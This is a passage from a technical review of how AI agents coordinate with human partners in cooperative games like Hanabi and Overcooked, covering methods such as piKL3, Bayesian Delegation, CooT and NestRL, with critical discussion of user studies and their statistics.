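Scores did not differ reliably between the agents (p = .709). With 87 games per agent and a wide spread of results, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Participants scored higher in their second set of three games than in their first (p = .009), whichever agent came second, so they were probably still learning how to play with a program.

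Participants' opinions were much less balanced. They preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it easier to understand and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it the better and more reliable player. Only the ratings of mental effort showed no clear difference between the agents. Some participants found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on working with it. After it failed to act on several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

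Much of the difference came from experienced players. The 19 people who rated their own experience above 5 on a seven-point scale judged Other-Play far more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Hu and colleagues had already noticed that their agent used colour hints in a way experienced players typically don't, though they expected people to understand it easily. SmartBot follows common human conventions, so an experienced player can often tell what its hints mean.

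Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and over three games they scored more with it (57, 68 and 70 points) than with SmartBot (28, 48 and 35). All three still preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. The study included only one learned agent and one hand-written agent, so it can't show that people dislike learned agents in general.

### An agent trained with a clone of one player

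Neither agent in that study used recordings of people. In the same year, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held an internal contest for Hanabi agents that could play well with strangers. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which Kantack built with a very small model of human play.

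Cyclone gives each possible move a value by adding up 12 considerations, each multiplied by a weight:

value of a move = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + … + w₁₂ × f₁₂

Most f terms are the probability that the move leads to a particular event, such as playing a playable card. If that event has a weight of 1 and discarding a safe card has a weight of 0.1, playing a card with an even chance of being playable is worth 0.5 and discarding a card that is certainly safe is worth 0.1. Other terms cover the partner's likely next move and whether a hint singles out one card, which people often do to signal that the card is playable.

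Kantack first adjusted the weights to match 376 decisions from his own games. The resulting clone matched his move 64.2% of the time. He then searched for the weights that scored highest with the clone as a partner. The final agent discarded more readily than the clone and put more than six times as much weight on its partner playing a playable card. Kantack suggests that it had learned to do most of the discarding itself because it was better than its partner at judging which cards the team could spare.

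In the contest, 21 people played two games with each of seven agents. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an agent trained with off-belief learning. Kantack doesn't specify the off-belief agent's level or how the contest counted games that ended with no lives left. Cyclone had averaged more than 20 points with two people during development. The lower average with 21 strangers shows that results from such a small test group can be misleading, but it is still impressive that practice with a clone of one person prepared an agent for so many others.

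### How piKL3 uses human play

A clone, meaning a model trained to imitate human play, often plays worse than the people it copies, and an agent that practises with it may come to rely on its unrealistic reactions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method called piKL3, meant to correct both problems. It builds on piKL, a search method that researchers have also used in the strategy game Diplomacy.

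PiKL looks for good moves but stays close to what people do. Let C(a | h) be the probability that a clone of human play chooses action a after history h, and let Q(a | h) be the number of further points that a search expects from that action. The agent chooses actions with probability

P(a | h) ∝ C(a | h) × exp(Q(a | h) / λ)

where λ sets how strongly human habits count. In common-payoff games, it usually works better to take the most probable action every time, which is the one that maximises

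Q(a | h) + λ × log C(a | h)

Suppose people would give a certain hint 60% of the time and discard a certain card 10% of the time, and the search estimates 18 more points after the hint and 19 after the discard. With λ = 1, the hint is worth 18 − 0.51 = 17.49 and the discard 19 − 2.30 = 16.70, so the agent gives the hint. With λ = 0.5, the values are 17.74 and 17.85, so it discards. A smaller λ therefore produces stronger but less human-like play.

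The first step uses this rule to build a better model of people. Hu and colleagues trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player games from Board Game Arena. It averaged 19.72 points with a copy of itself and predicted 64% of people's moves in games it hadn't seen. The program then generated 250,000 new games in which both players used the rule to search for better moves, each with its own randomly drawn λ. A new network learned to imitate these games, with a setting for the approximate size of λ. Changing this setting changes the simulated player's skill. Paired with a copy of itself, it averages 21.81 points when λ is around 10 and 22.66 when λ is around 1.

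This range was supposed to run from average to exceptional players, but even its lower end looks too strong, since the human games in the training data averaged only 15.88 points. Badly matched partners and lapses of attention may explain some of that gap, but an agent whose practice partner nearly always plays well gets little experience of recovering from a beginner's mistakes.

In the second step, an agent learns a best response to this human model, whose skill setting changes from game to game. During training, the agent estimates the value of a move by assuming that its later moves will maximise Q(a | h) + λ × log C(a | h), where C is again the original clone and λ is only 0.1. If people would make one move half the time and another 1% of the time, the agent prefers the unusual move only if its estimated value is at least 0.1 × log 50, or about 0.4 points, higher. The agent therefore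 no longer departs from human conventions for small gains that may come from a quirk of the simulated partner.

The third step is a search during the game, in case the partner does something the agent never met in training. A belief network uses the moves so far to generate hands that the agent could be holding. For each legal move, the program simulates the rest of the game with a sample of these hands, using the human model for the partner's moves. It runs about 5,000 simulations per turn. The rule now keeps the agent close to its own trained policy instead of the clone, with λ = 2. The search favors a move that the policy would make 1% of the time over one it would make half the time only if the rarer move's average simulated score is almost eight points higher, so it corrects serious blunders and otherwise changes little.

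When piKL3 estimates its own cards, it assumes that its partner plays like its human model. Hu and colleagues avoided having to estimate the partner's skill by searching with a version of the human model that has no skill setting.

### piKL3 with strangers and with experts

In the first of two experiments, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through online forums, social media and Hanabi chat groups. Each tester played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to the clone and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. To hide the partners' identities, the researchers gave everyone random usernames, switched off the chat and made the agents wait before moving. A team that lost all its lives scored 0. The table gives the average scores, grouped by testers' self-rated skill.

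| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The experts' low overall average is the most striking result, though it is less certain than it looks. PiKL3's 2.64-point lead over them is about 1.4 times its standard error if we treat the two sets of games as independent. A comparison within testers might be more precise, but Hu and colleagues don't report one. Experts played superbly with other experts and poorly with beginners, a pattern the averages hide. Hu and colleagues note that experts share a few well-known sets of conventions and that many play mostly with people they know. Part of their skill, like that of agents trained by self-play,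 is therefore specific to playing with one another.

The experiment doesn't show that piKL3 is better than the plain best response. Its average lead of 0.45 points adds up to 25 points over 56 games, and 20 of those came from a single game with one of the two newcomers. With the other 54 testers, both agents averaged about 17.4. PiKL3 scored 2.4 points higher with experts, but 14 games are too few to rule out chance.

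The second experiment tested that possible advantage. Experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents, and this time they knew which agent they were playing with. They earned $0.60 per point, and a lost game again counted as 0. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response (p = .097). They reached the perfect score of 25 in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the plain best response (p = .058).

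The results favour piKL3, but neither difference is statistically significant by the usual standard. The reported p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction. The standard errors in the paper imply two-sided p-values of roughly .19 and .11. Games played by the same expert are also likely to be similar, which further weakens the evidence.

Experts averaged several points more with each agent in this experiment than in the first. The two experiments had different groups of experts and different pay, but practice with the same two agents is a likely reason for the higher scores. A person who has learned how an agent plays can avoid the hints it misreads, much as participants in Overcooked learned to step out of a rigid partner's way.

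Both agents learned from the same human games, so the comparison can't show how much human data helps. It also can't show which part of piKL3 matters. Hu and colleagues didn't have the budget to test versions without the range of skill levels, the pull towards human play or the search during the game, so any one of these could account for the whole difference.

They also left out agents trained without human data, because such agents score only about 16 points with a similar clone, while their own two agents score about 23. Those scores are weak evidence of how well the agents would play with people, since the plain best response averaged 23.19 with the clone it had trained with but 16.73 with the testers. An agent that had never trained with the clone might lose far fewer points, or none, when paired with people instead.

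### Off-belief agents and later tests

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer a fuller comparison in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, though with human proxies instead of people. They trained the proxies first by cloning play from 101,096 two-player games on the website hanab.live, then by self-play with a penalty for diverging from the clone. Cloning alone produced brittle players that scored 0 in 11% to 18% of games with a copy of themselves. Self-play reduced this to 0.1% or less, but lowered accuracy in predicting human moves by three to eight percentage points.

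Researchers who enter the challenge can train on 1,858 of the two-player games but can't download the proxies, so they can't tune an agent to them. Each agent plays 1,000 games with the proxies, and a team that loses all its lives scores 0. The table gives results for several methods.

| Method | Human games used | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone, full data | 101,096 | 22.59 | 23 |
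| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning did better than a best response built on a small set of human games and worse than one built on the full set, so the value of human data seems to depend heavily on how much there is. The agent with the full data had an easier test, however, because its practice partner and the proxies had learned from the same games. The scoring rule also matters a lot. At least half of Other-Play's games ended with 19 points or more, but games that counted as 0 pulled its average down to about 14.

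The challenge included DeepSeek-R1, a language model without special training in Hanabi. It averaged 5.43 points over a small sample of games, and 9.91 when the researchers gave it a description of the conventions that hanab.live players use. In three-player games it scored 14.62, slightly higher than the other entrants, but that comparison did not include an off-belief agent. Newer language models may do considerably better.

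The games that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 23.37 points, far above the 15.88 on Board Game Arena, and all the players followed variants of one family of conventions. An agent that does well with the proxies has therefore shown that it can work with imitations of skilled players from one community. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to validate the proxies by having people play with them.

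Recent studies with real players have mostly measured what people think of their partners. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds each with another person, a hand-written agent and a learned agent. The study was designed to validate questionnaires about teamwork, not to find the best agent. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared eight agents, including off-belief agents at three levels. The study couldn't include piKL3 because the agent's creators had not released it, citing difficulties with the human data they had bought.

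The 241 participants each played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they had. About 60 people played with each agent, and the first game with each was practice. Afterwards, participants rated how well they and the agent had worked together, whether they had understood each other, and how much they trusted it. The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the hand-written programs, so people's preference for SmartBot in the earlier study did not reflect a general objection to learned agents.

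In the later study, participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar ratings. Siu and colleagues call this largely consistent with their earlier result, but participants in that study clearly preferred SmartBot. Experience may explain the difference. Most participants in the first study considered themselves experienced, and the novices in that study rated the two agents about equally. The new participants came mainly from a university's general volunteer pool, which probably included fewer keen Hanabi players.

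The later study confirmed that people's ratings of an agent depend only loosely on the team's score. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. Several measures of how the agents behaved with other programs predicted the ratings at least as well as the score did.

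## Inferring a partner's intentions during play

Most of the Hanabi agents interpret a partner's moves in a way that is fixed before the game. An agent can instead start with an uncertain estimate of its partner and revise it with every move. Overcooked suits this approach because the main thing hidden from an agent is which job the other cook intends to do.

### From a few steps to a goal

The agent first lists the subtasks its partner could be doing, such as fetching a plate or fetching an onion. For each subtask, it estimates how likely the partner's observed moves would be if the partner were doing it, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each subtask. Finally, it chooses something useful to do while the partner does the most likely one.

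Suppose the plates are on the left and the onions on the right, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each job. A person fetching a plate steps left with probability 0.8, and a person fetching an onion does so with probability 0.2. Each step to the left is therefore four times likelier under "fetch a plate". After two of them,

P(plate | two steps left) = (0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 0.94

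The agent leaves the plate to its partner and fetches the onion.

Suppose the agent comes up the same narrow aisle, and the person steps back to the right to avoid a collision. If the agent treats this as an ordinary step, it takes the step as evidence that the person wants the onion, and the probability of "plate" drops to 0.8. A second step back lowers it to 0.5, where it started. If the step back had been the person's first move, the agent would have given the onion a probability of 0.8 and gone for a plate itself, so both cooks would have been going for a plate.

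The agent can correct this by taking its own position into account. If anyone in that aisle would have stepped back, whatever they were fetching, the move is equally likely under both jobs and the estimate should stay at 0.94. But the agent then needs a model of how people react to it, which is harder to build than a model of how they walk to the plates.

### Bayesian Delegation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, turned this idea into a full planning program called Bayesian Delegation. It considers every way of assigning the cooks to the available subtasks, including having two cooks share one. With two cooks and two subtasks, there are four possible assignments. The program rules out subtasks that can't begin yet and gives more initial weight to those the team can finish quickly. After each move, it updates the probability of each assignment, picks the most likely one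 and plans its own part in it.

The likelihood of a move comes from a planner, not from recordings of people:

P(move | subtask) ∝ exp(β × Q(move, subtask))

Q measures how much the move helps to complete the subtask, and β sets how reliably the program expects others to choose the best move. When β is 0, the program expects random moves and learns nothing from them. In the plate example, going left has probability 0.8 if β times the difference in Q between the two directions is ln 4, or about 1.39. Doubling β would make each step 16 times as likely under one job as under the other. Two steps toward a job would then give it a probability of 0.996 instead of 0.94, but a single sidestep at the start would give the wrong job a probability of 0.94.

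If the other cook seems to be on a different subtask, the program predicts that cook's route and plans around it. It assumes the other cook treats everyone else as stationary, so it is poorly prepared for someone who steps aside to let it pass. If the two cooks seem to share a subtask, the program plans for both as though it controlled them, then carries out its own part. This joint planning lets cooks pass food across a counter without any rule for doing so.

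The researchers compared the full program with versions that lacked one part, in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table gives the average number of steps that teams of identical cooks took, with a limit of 100.

| Version | Two cooks | Three cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same initial beliefs, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Even initial beliefs, updated | 50.4 | 56.8 |

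With two cooks, updating beliefs saved about two steps, which is within the margin of error, while sensible initial beliefs saved 15. With three cooks, updating saved about seven. Much of what looks like inferring a partner's intentions can therefore come from knowing which job is worth doing next. Identical cooks also start with nearly the same beliefs, so they have less need to observe each other than strangers do. When paired with a program that ignored its partner and took whichever job it could finish soonest, the full version needed 58.9 steps and the version that never updated its beliefs needed 63.3.

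Updating beliefs about a partner's intentions mattered most when the team had to settle on one of several equally good plans. In one kitchen, a counter separated the cooks, so neither could make a salad alone. They could assemble it in three orders, and cooks that never updated their beliefs often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other lettuce, because neither would put anything down.

In these experiments, forty-five people watched short scenes of two cooks and judged what each was trying to do. The program's estimates matched their judgements better than those of the simpler versions did. That makes it a good model of an onlooker, which is useful, but the experiments didn't test teamwork because no one played with the program.

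### Assumed goals or learned habits

Bayesian Delegation needs no human data because it assumes that people choose moves that serve their goals. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares this kind of model, in an autonomous driving task, with one that learns how people act without assuming anything about why, as a behaviour clone does. It tests an ideal version of the theory-of-mind model and several versions whose assumptions about the human are wrong.

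The main difference between the approaches is how they fail when their assumptions are wrong. If someone moves the plates to the other side of the kitchen, a goal-based model immediately predicts that a person who wants a plate will go there. A model of habits may keep predicting the old route until it has data from new games. But if people regularly step aside for others and the goal-based model can't represent this, more data won't correct its predictions, whereas a flexible learned model can learn the pattern. A goal-based model is therefore most attractive when data are scarce and people's reasons are fairly obvious.

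### Adapting from past games

An agent can also adapt without explicitly identifying its partner's goals. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on games between simulated partners and agents that had learned a best response to them. The 36 partners had hidden likes and dislikes, as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. In each training example, the network was given several past games with one partner, followed by an unrelated moment from the data, and had to predict what the best-response agent would do. To predict this well, it had to infer from the past games what kind of partner it had.

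During play, CooT takes its last five games as input and never changes its weights. It averaged 68.8 points across five kitchens with unfamiliar simulated partners, compared with 56.3 for the next-best method in the main comparison. A network that imitated the same best-response agents without seeing any past games averaged 50.8. The 18-point difference roughly measures what the history adds, though the two networks also differed in design.

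Labelling the partner explicitly worked badly here. PACE, which trains a network to identify which training partner it is playing with, averaged only 36.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that compressing a partner's behaviour into a compact code loses important details and can mislead the agent when the partner is new.

CooT adapts over whole games, much more slowly than an agent that interprets individual steps. When the researchers switched its simulated partner without warning, CooT took one to six games to recover. Its scores fell when it kept more than five games in memory, which the researchers attribute to outdated information about the partner.

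Thirty-six people also played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53.0 with the next best agent, which had trained with a varied population of partners. Half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. They rated it only slightly higher for adaptivity than the next best agent (3.1 against 2.9), and an average over all eight rounds doesn't show how much of CooT's lead came from adapting. Tests with simulated partners in the same kitchen were a poor guide to this result. In those tests, CooT scored slightly below the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent, which came last with people at 40.5.

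### Partners who adapt in turn

People adjust to an agent while it is adjusting to them, and this can keep a team from agreeing. Suppose two cooks must work on the same recipe, there are two to choose from, and each cook copies the other's last choice. If they start with different recipes, they will keep swapping and never match. The team would do better if one of them stopped adapting and let the other follow.

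Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, train agents for such partners in stages. The first stage uses fixed, hand-designed players that don't model their partner. A second group of agents learns to adapt to these players and is then frozen. The final agent trains with the frozen group, so it learns how its own behaviour changes what an adaptive partner does. The stages resemble the levels of k-level reasoning in Hanabi, but the players at the lowest level have a preferred recipe instead of acting at random.

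The test kitchen offers three recipes, each needing one ingredient from either cook's side. Agents in the middle group learned to wait until their partner had shown which recipe it was pursuing. The final agent learned to commit to a recipe before its adaptive partner, which it did in about 80% of games, and the partner followed in 84% of those.

In another version of the task, partners could make only some of the recipes. The final agent picked up one ingredient and watched how its partner responded. A partner that could make that recipe usually fetched the matching ingredient sooner, after a median of 12 steps instead of 29. If the recipe didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to one that did in 61% of games, though only 21% of those games then succeeded. Unlike Bayesian Delegation, which updates on whatever its partner happens to do, this agent acts in a way that prompts its partner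 to reveal which recipes it can make.

Biswas and colleagues tried the staged training with six agent designs, several of which had a component for modelling the partner. It raised success with adaptive partners for all six, by 19 to 57 percentage points. PACE rose from 56% to 83%, and their own design from 63% to 82%. The choice of training partners therefore made a large difference even when the modelling method stayed the same. However, the comparison gives staged training an advantage, because the test partners were new agents produced in the same way as the middle group, and agents trained in the original way had met only the fixed players.

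In a user study, 25 participants played ten games with the NestRL agent and ten with PACE trained in its original way. Teams delivered a dish in 79.6% of games with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). Success with NestRL rose over the five games of a round, while success with PACE stayed flat. Participants also found NestRL more adaptive and felt less time pressure with it. Staged training had brought PACE level with NestRL in simulation, so NestRL's advantage with people may come from its training rather than its design.

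### Language models as partners

A language model can describe a partner in words, so a designer doesn't need to list every subtask in advance or calculate likelihoods. But such a model is slow, and a cook who pauses for several seconds gets in the way. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. A small, fast one chooses the next job from a list of 21. In the background, a larger one (GPT-4o in the main version) uses the partner's recent moves to estimate what they know about the recipes, how they prefer to work and what they intend to do. The small model receives these estimates as text.

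In the first experiment, a person followed a fixed strategy with each version of the agent five times in each kitchen. The researchers ran HLAgent, an earlier language-model agent, without the messages it usually receives from the human player.

| Agent | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPMT | 121 | 101 | 104 |
| DPMT without the partner-reasoning module | 44 | 23 | 9 |
| HLAgent | 99 | 60 | 87 |

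Removing the module lowered the score by 77 to 95 points, but this overstates the benefit of inferring the partner's intentions. Without the module, DPMT did far worse than HLAgent, which never had one. The module's instructions also covered ingredients, orders and tools, and removing the module left the small model without the larger one's help. A fairer test would have kept the large model and had it reason only about the cooking. Li and colleagues also removed the three kinds of partner reasoning one at a time, and the score fell each time. This is better evidence that the module's contents matter, but it is limited because each condition had only five games.

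Thirty people then played with the same agents. DPMT again scored highest in every kitchen, and participants rated it about 4 out of 5, compared with about 3 for HLAgent and 2 for DPMT without the module. These ratings combined skill, smooth teamwork and apparent understanding, so a weaker agent's poor cooking may have lowered its ratings on all three.

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison. Its agent, which used GPT-4o mini, made burgers with a person in a ring-shaped kitchen. Hand-written rules kept the agent working at all times, and the language model adjusted its plans. A separate module summarised the person's habits and suggested how the agent should respond. Each of the 68 participants played with this module on and with it off, while the rest of the agent kept running. Participants played in one of four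 groups, which differed in who could send messages.

The module had no significant effect on team performance, but people understood the agent better and felt that it understood them better. They based these impressions more on what the agent did than on what it wrote. Two-way messaging lowered performance, and most participants found messages a burden while they were trying to cook.

The agent's design may explain why the module didn't raise the score. It produced a new summary every 75 steps, or about six times in a 500-step game, which is too slow to detect that someone is on the way to get a plate. Its conclusions were also general. In one example, it inferred that the person prioritized the orders closest to expiring, but the agent's rules already prioritized those orders, so the inference may not have changed what the agent did even if it was correct.

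The two studies do not show how much a language model's reasoning about its partner adds to the score. DPMT's large effect comes from testing a version with too much removed to isolate that reasoning, and the other study's null result comes from an agent that had little use for its inferences. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies.

### Knowing and acting

A model may describe its partner's beliefs correctly but not use that knowledge when it acts. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately, with teams made up entirely of language models. The agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, can enter only certain rooms and can send only a few messages. A task counts as solved if the objects end up in the right state. After the game, the researchers ask each agent what a teammate knows.

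On the harder set of tasks, seven models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly on average, but each solved only 3% to 8% of the tasks in a single attempt. None solved any task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 37 to problems with sharing or using knowledge. In one, an agent told its teammates which cabinet to use after they had put the object in the wrong one. In another, an agent repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter.

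These models sometimes act better than they answer questions about beliefs. On the standard set, four of the seven models did better at the tasks than at the belief questions, and a fifth did equally well at both. Gemini Flash solved 42.5% of the tasks and answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, though for two of the other three the gap was under three points. The researchers' program also wrote the harder tasks using examples that models had mostly failed to solve, which would lower the scores for acting but not necessarily those for answering. The results do show that a model can be better at one than the other, so a good score on belief questions doesn't establish that an agent will be a good partner.

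Accuracy has a further limitation, which Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, analyse. Suppose acting on a correct belief gains one point compared with playing safe, and acting on a wrong one loses c points. If the agent's beliefs are correct with probability a, acting on them gains a − (1 − a)c on average. This is positive only if

a > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake loses three times what a success gains, the agent should act only when its probability of being right is above 0.75. If a mistake loses nine times as much, the probability must be above 0.9. In the plate example, one step to the left gives a probability of 0.8, so the agent should act in the first case but wait for another step in the second.

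Beaumaster and Schrater measured how accurate beliefs about partners must be before acting on them helps, using a version of Hanabi in which each of four simulated players follows one of two opposite hint conventions. The threshold was 62% when the team had five lives and about 85% when it had one. In a task where a coordinator assigned workers to jobs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified workers' types correctly only half the time, well below the accuracy needed if errors were random. The coordinator still did better by acting on the model's answers, because only about 1% of the mistakes were the kind that did serious harm to the results.

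Several copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. When a teammate had received a hint in the Hanabi games, Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged that teammate's convention 11% of the time. Three copies were all wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.15% if their errors had been independent. The team played worse because no copy could make up for another's misreading. A person would face this problem on a team with several copies, but not when paired with a single agent.

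## Testing partner agents with real people

Tests with simulated partners can rank agents in the wrong order, as they did with CooT and the Hidden-Utility Self-Play agent in Coordination Ring. Anyone judging a claim that an agent is a good partner needs to know who it played with, for how long, and what the researchers compared it with.

### Human proxies and real people

A human proxy can play thousands of games at almost no cost, and it gives every agent exactly the same partner. This makes it useful for screening out bad agents before recruiting human participants, but it can't adjust to an agent as people do.

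Suppose one agent always takes the same path to the serving area, even when someone is in the way, and another goes around people. With the proxy, teams deliver 6 soups per game with the rigid agent and 10 with the flexible one. A person who keeps bumping into the rigid agent might learn to stay off its path, so that their team delivers 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 soups over five games, while teams with the flexible agent deliver 10 every time. The average difference is then 2 soups instead of 4. By the fifth game the scores are equal and no longer show the rigid agent's fault, because the person has learned to work around it.

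A proxy can also make an agent look too good if it resembles the agent's practice partner, and the proxy inherits any flaws in the recordings. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that 58% of the actions in the human data for Overcooked are "do nothing", perhaps because the game ran too fast for players to react at every step. Clones trained on these data stand still most of the time. Carroll and colleagues made a stuck clone move at random, while another group removed the option of standing still. Two papers that report scores "with a human proxy" may therefore have used quite different partners. People may pause to wait for the soup or to let the other cook pass, and neither fix captures these reasons. Yu and colleagues also found that the clones cover only part of the range of human play.

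Some researchers test agents by pairing them with self-play checkpoints, treating the early checkpoints as unskilled players. In *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents*, Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati (2024) found that self-play agents learn Overcooked in a different pattern from people, and that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a less skilled person. For instance, a human beginner may be slow but know from the instructions that someone has to serve the soup, while a half-trained network might fetch onions quickly and never serve anything.

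Checkpoints can still be useful in training, since Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with them and did well with people. But a good score with an early checkpoint is weak evidence that an agent can help a beginner. Such tests remain common. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes an agent that trains with 16 self-play partners, using checkpoints to vary their skill. Its test partners are new agents produced by the same procedure, so a high score shows that it can work with new partners similar to those it trained with.

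### One partner or several

Researchers can give each participant one agent or have everyone play with several. Playing with several makes a study more precise, because the same person's skill affects every score. Let σ be the spread (standard deviation) of scores between people, n the number of people who play with each agent, and ρ the correlation between one person's scores with two agents. The standard error, or typical sampling error, of the difference between the agents is

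separate groups: √(2σ² / n)

same people: √(2σ²(1 − ρ) / n)

If scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, 30 people play with each agent, and the correlation between a person's scores with the two agents is 0.5, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is about 1.03 points with separate groups and 0.73 when the same people play with both agents. The second design also needs 30 people instead of 60.

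When each person plays with more than one agent, what they learn from the first affects how they play with the second. Varying the order balances the effects of general practice, but habits learned from a particular partner can still distort the comparison. In a cooking game, for example, someone who has learned to step aside for a rigid agent may keep doing so for a flexible one. Researchers can check for this by comparing only the games each person played with their first agent, but this leaves less data.

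A study in which each participant plays with only one agent avoids the problem, but its participants can't say which partner they prefer. Researchers can only compare ratings from different people, some of whom rate more generously than others.

### How many training runs

Researchers usually want to show that a training method works, but participants play with particular agents, and two runs of the same method can produce very different partners. In Counter Circuit, Gessler and colleagues' ordinary self-play agents scored an average of 59 with partners they had not trained with, and the standard deviation was 57. Some pairs played almost as well as an agent paired with a copy of itself, and others failed completely.

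Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the variation between training runs of the same method. Suppose each method's scores with human partners vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a study compares one run of each method, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2) from this variation alone. Averaging over five runs of each method reduces that to about 6.

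Siu and colleagues' study of 241 Hanabi players used one instance of each type of agent, so its results are better evidence about those eight programs than about the methods behind them. If researchers choose the best of several runs of their own method for a user study, they should do the same for the rival methods.

### Length of play, experience and baselines

Short games with frequently changing partners come closest to testing zero-shot coordination, while a long session with one agent also measures how easily people learn to play with that agent. Both are worth knowing, but a single average score can't separate them. A study should report scores game by game, or at least compare the early games with the late ones.

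The average also depends on who took part. In the piKL3 study, human experts were the best partners for other experts and the worst for beginners, so a different mix of participants could have changed the overall ranking. Siu and colleagues asked about Hanabi experience and screened out people who didn't understand the rules, but they didn't record age or familiarity with AI. Most of their participants came from a subject pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and people elsewhere might react differently.

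An agent's score means little without something to compare it with. Sarkar and colleagues included two baselines in their Overcooked study, the average score of a person playing alone and the average with an expert human partner. If a team scores less than the person would alone, the agent is getting in the way. Testing the agent with a partner who stands still also helps, because a very capable agent may earn most of the points by itself.

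The conclusions from a test with people also depend on which methods it compares. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports scores with people for only its own method and one earlier method, HiPT, so a lead over HiPT can't show how the new method compares with cloning or Fictitious Co-Play.

Zhang and colleagues' study of agents trained with varied partners and kitchens is stronger in this respect. They trained most rival methods separately in each test kitchen, while their own agent had never seen any of those kitchens, which makes its lead more convincing. They also tested the methods with agents from other training runs, with cloned proxies and with people, so readers can compare the rankings. The first two tests covered all five standard kitchens, but the test with people covered only two.

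### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible conventions

Even a fair comparison may not measure the ability researchers have in mind. An agent that fails with a stranger may have misjudged its partner, or it may be in a situation it has never practised. Gessler and colleagues help separate these two causes by varying the starting positions. They collected new positions ten times during training and kept the total amount of practice the same. Because different agents never trained together, they couldn't develop shared conventions.

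Unfamiliar situations accounted for about 40% of the points lost with strangers in Coordination Ring, 58% in Counter Circuit and 87% in Forced Coordination, judging by how much the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank. Incompatible conventions may explain the rest, though some of it may come from situations the new starting positions still missed.

The standard kitchens require little communication because both cooks can see everything. In OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' new version, cooks see only nearby squares and choose from several ingredients. Researchers can also randomize where the cooks start. An indicator shows which soup to make, but only a cook standing close enough can see it. In the new test kitchens, one cook knows the recipe and has to communicate it to the other.

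The researchers built three kinds of kitchen, which differ in how the cooks can communicate the recipe. In the first, a cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to both players for a while. The second has no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a signal by trial and error during the game. The third has neither the button nor this feedback, so the cook who knows the recipe has to demonstrate it, for instance by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

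The table gives average scores in the simpler kitchen of each kind. The first column of numbers shows self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, and the others show agents paired with unfamiliar agents trained by the same method. Agents lose points for wrong deliveries, so scores can be negative.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, strangers | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
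|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe button | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Delivery feedback | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demonstration | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Varied starting positions barely helped agents in the first two kitchens, where strangers often delivered the wrong soup or stopped working. Fictitious Co-Play did best with strangers there, but it scored only 64 and 35 even when paired with a copy of itself. Gessler and colleagues used a small population of training partners, and a larger one might have helped.

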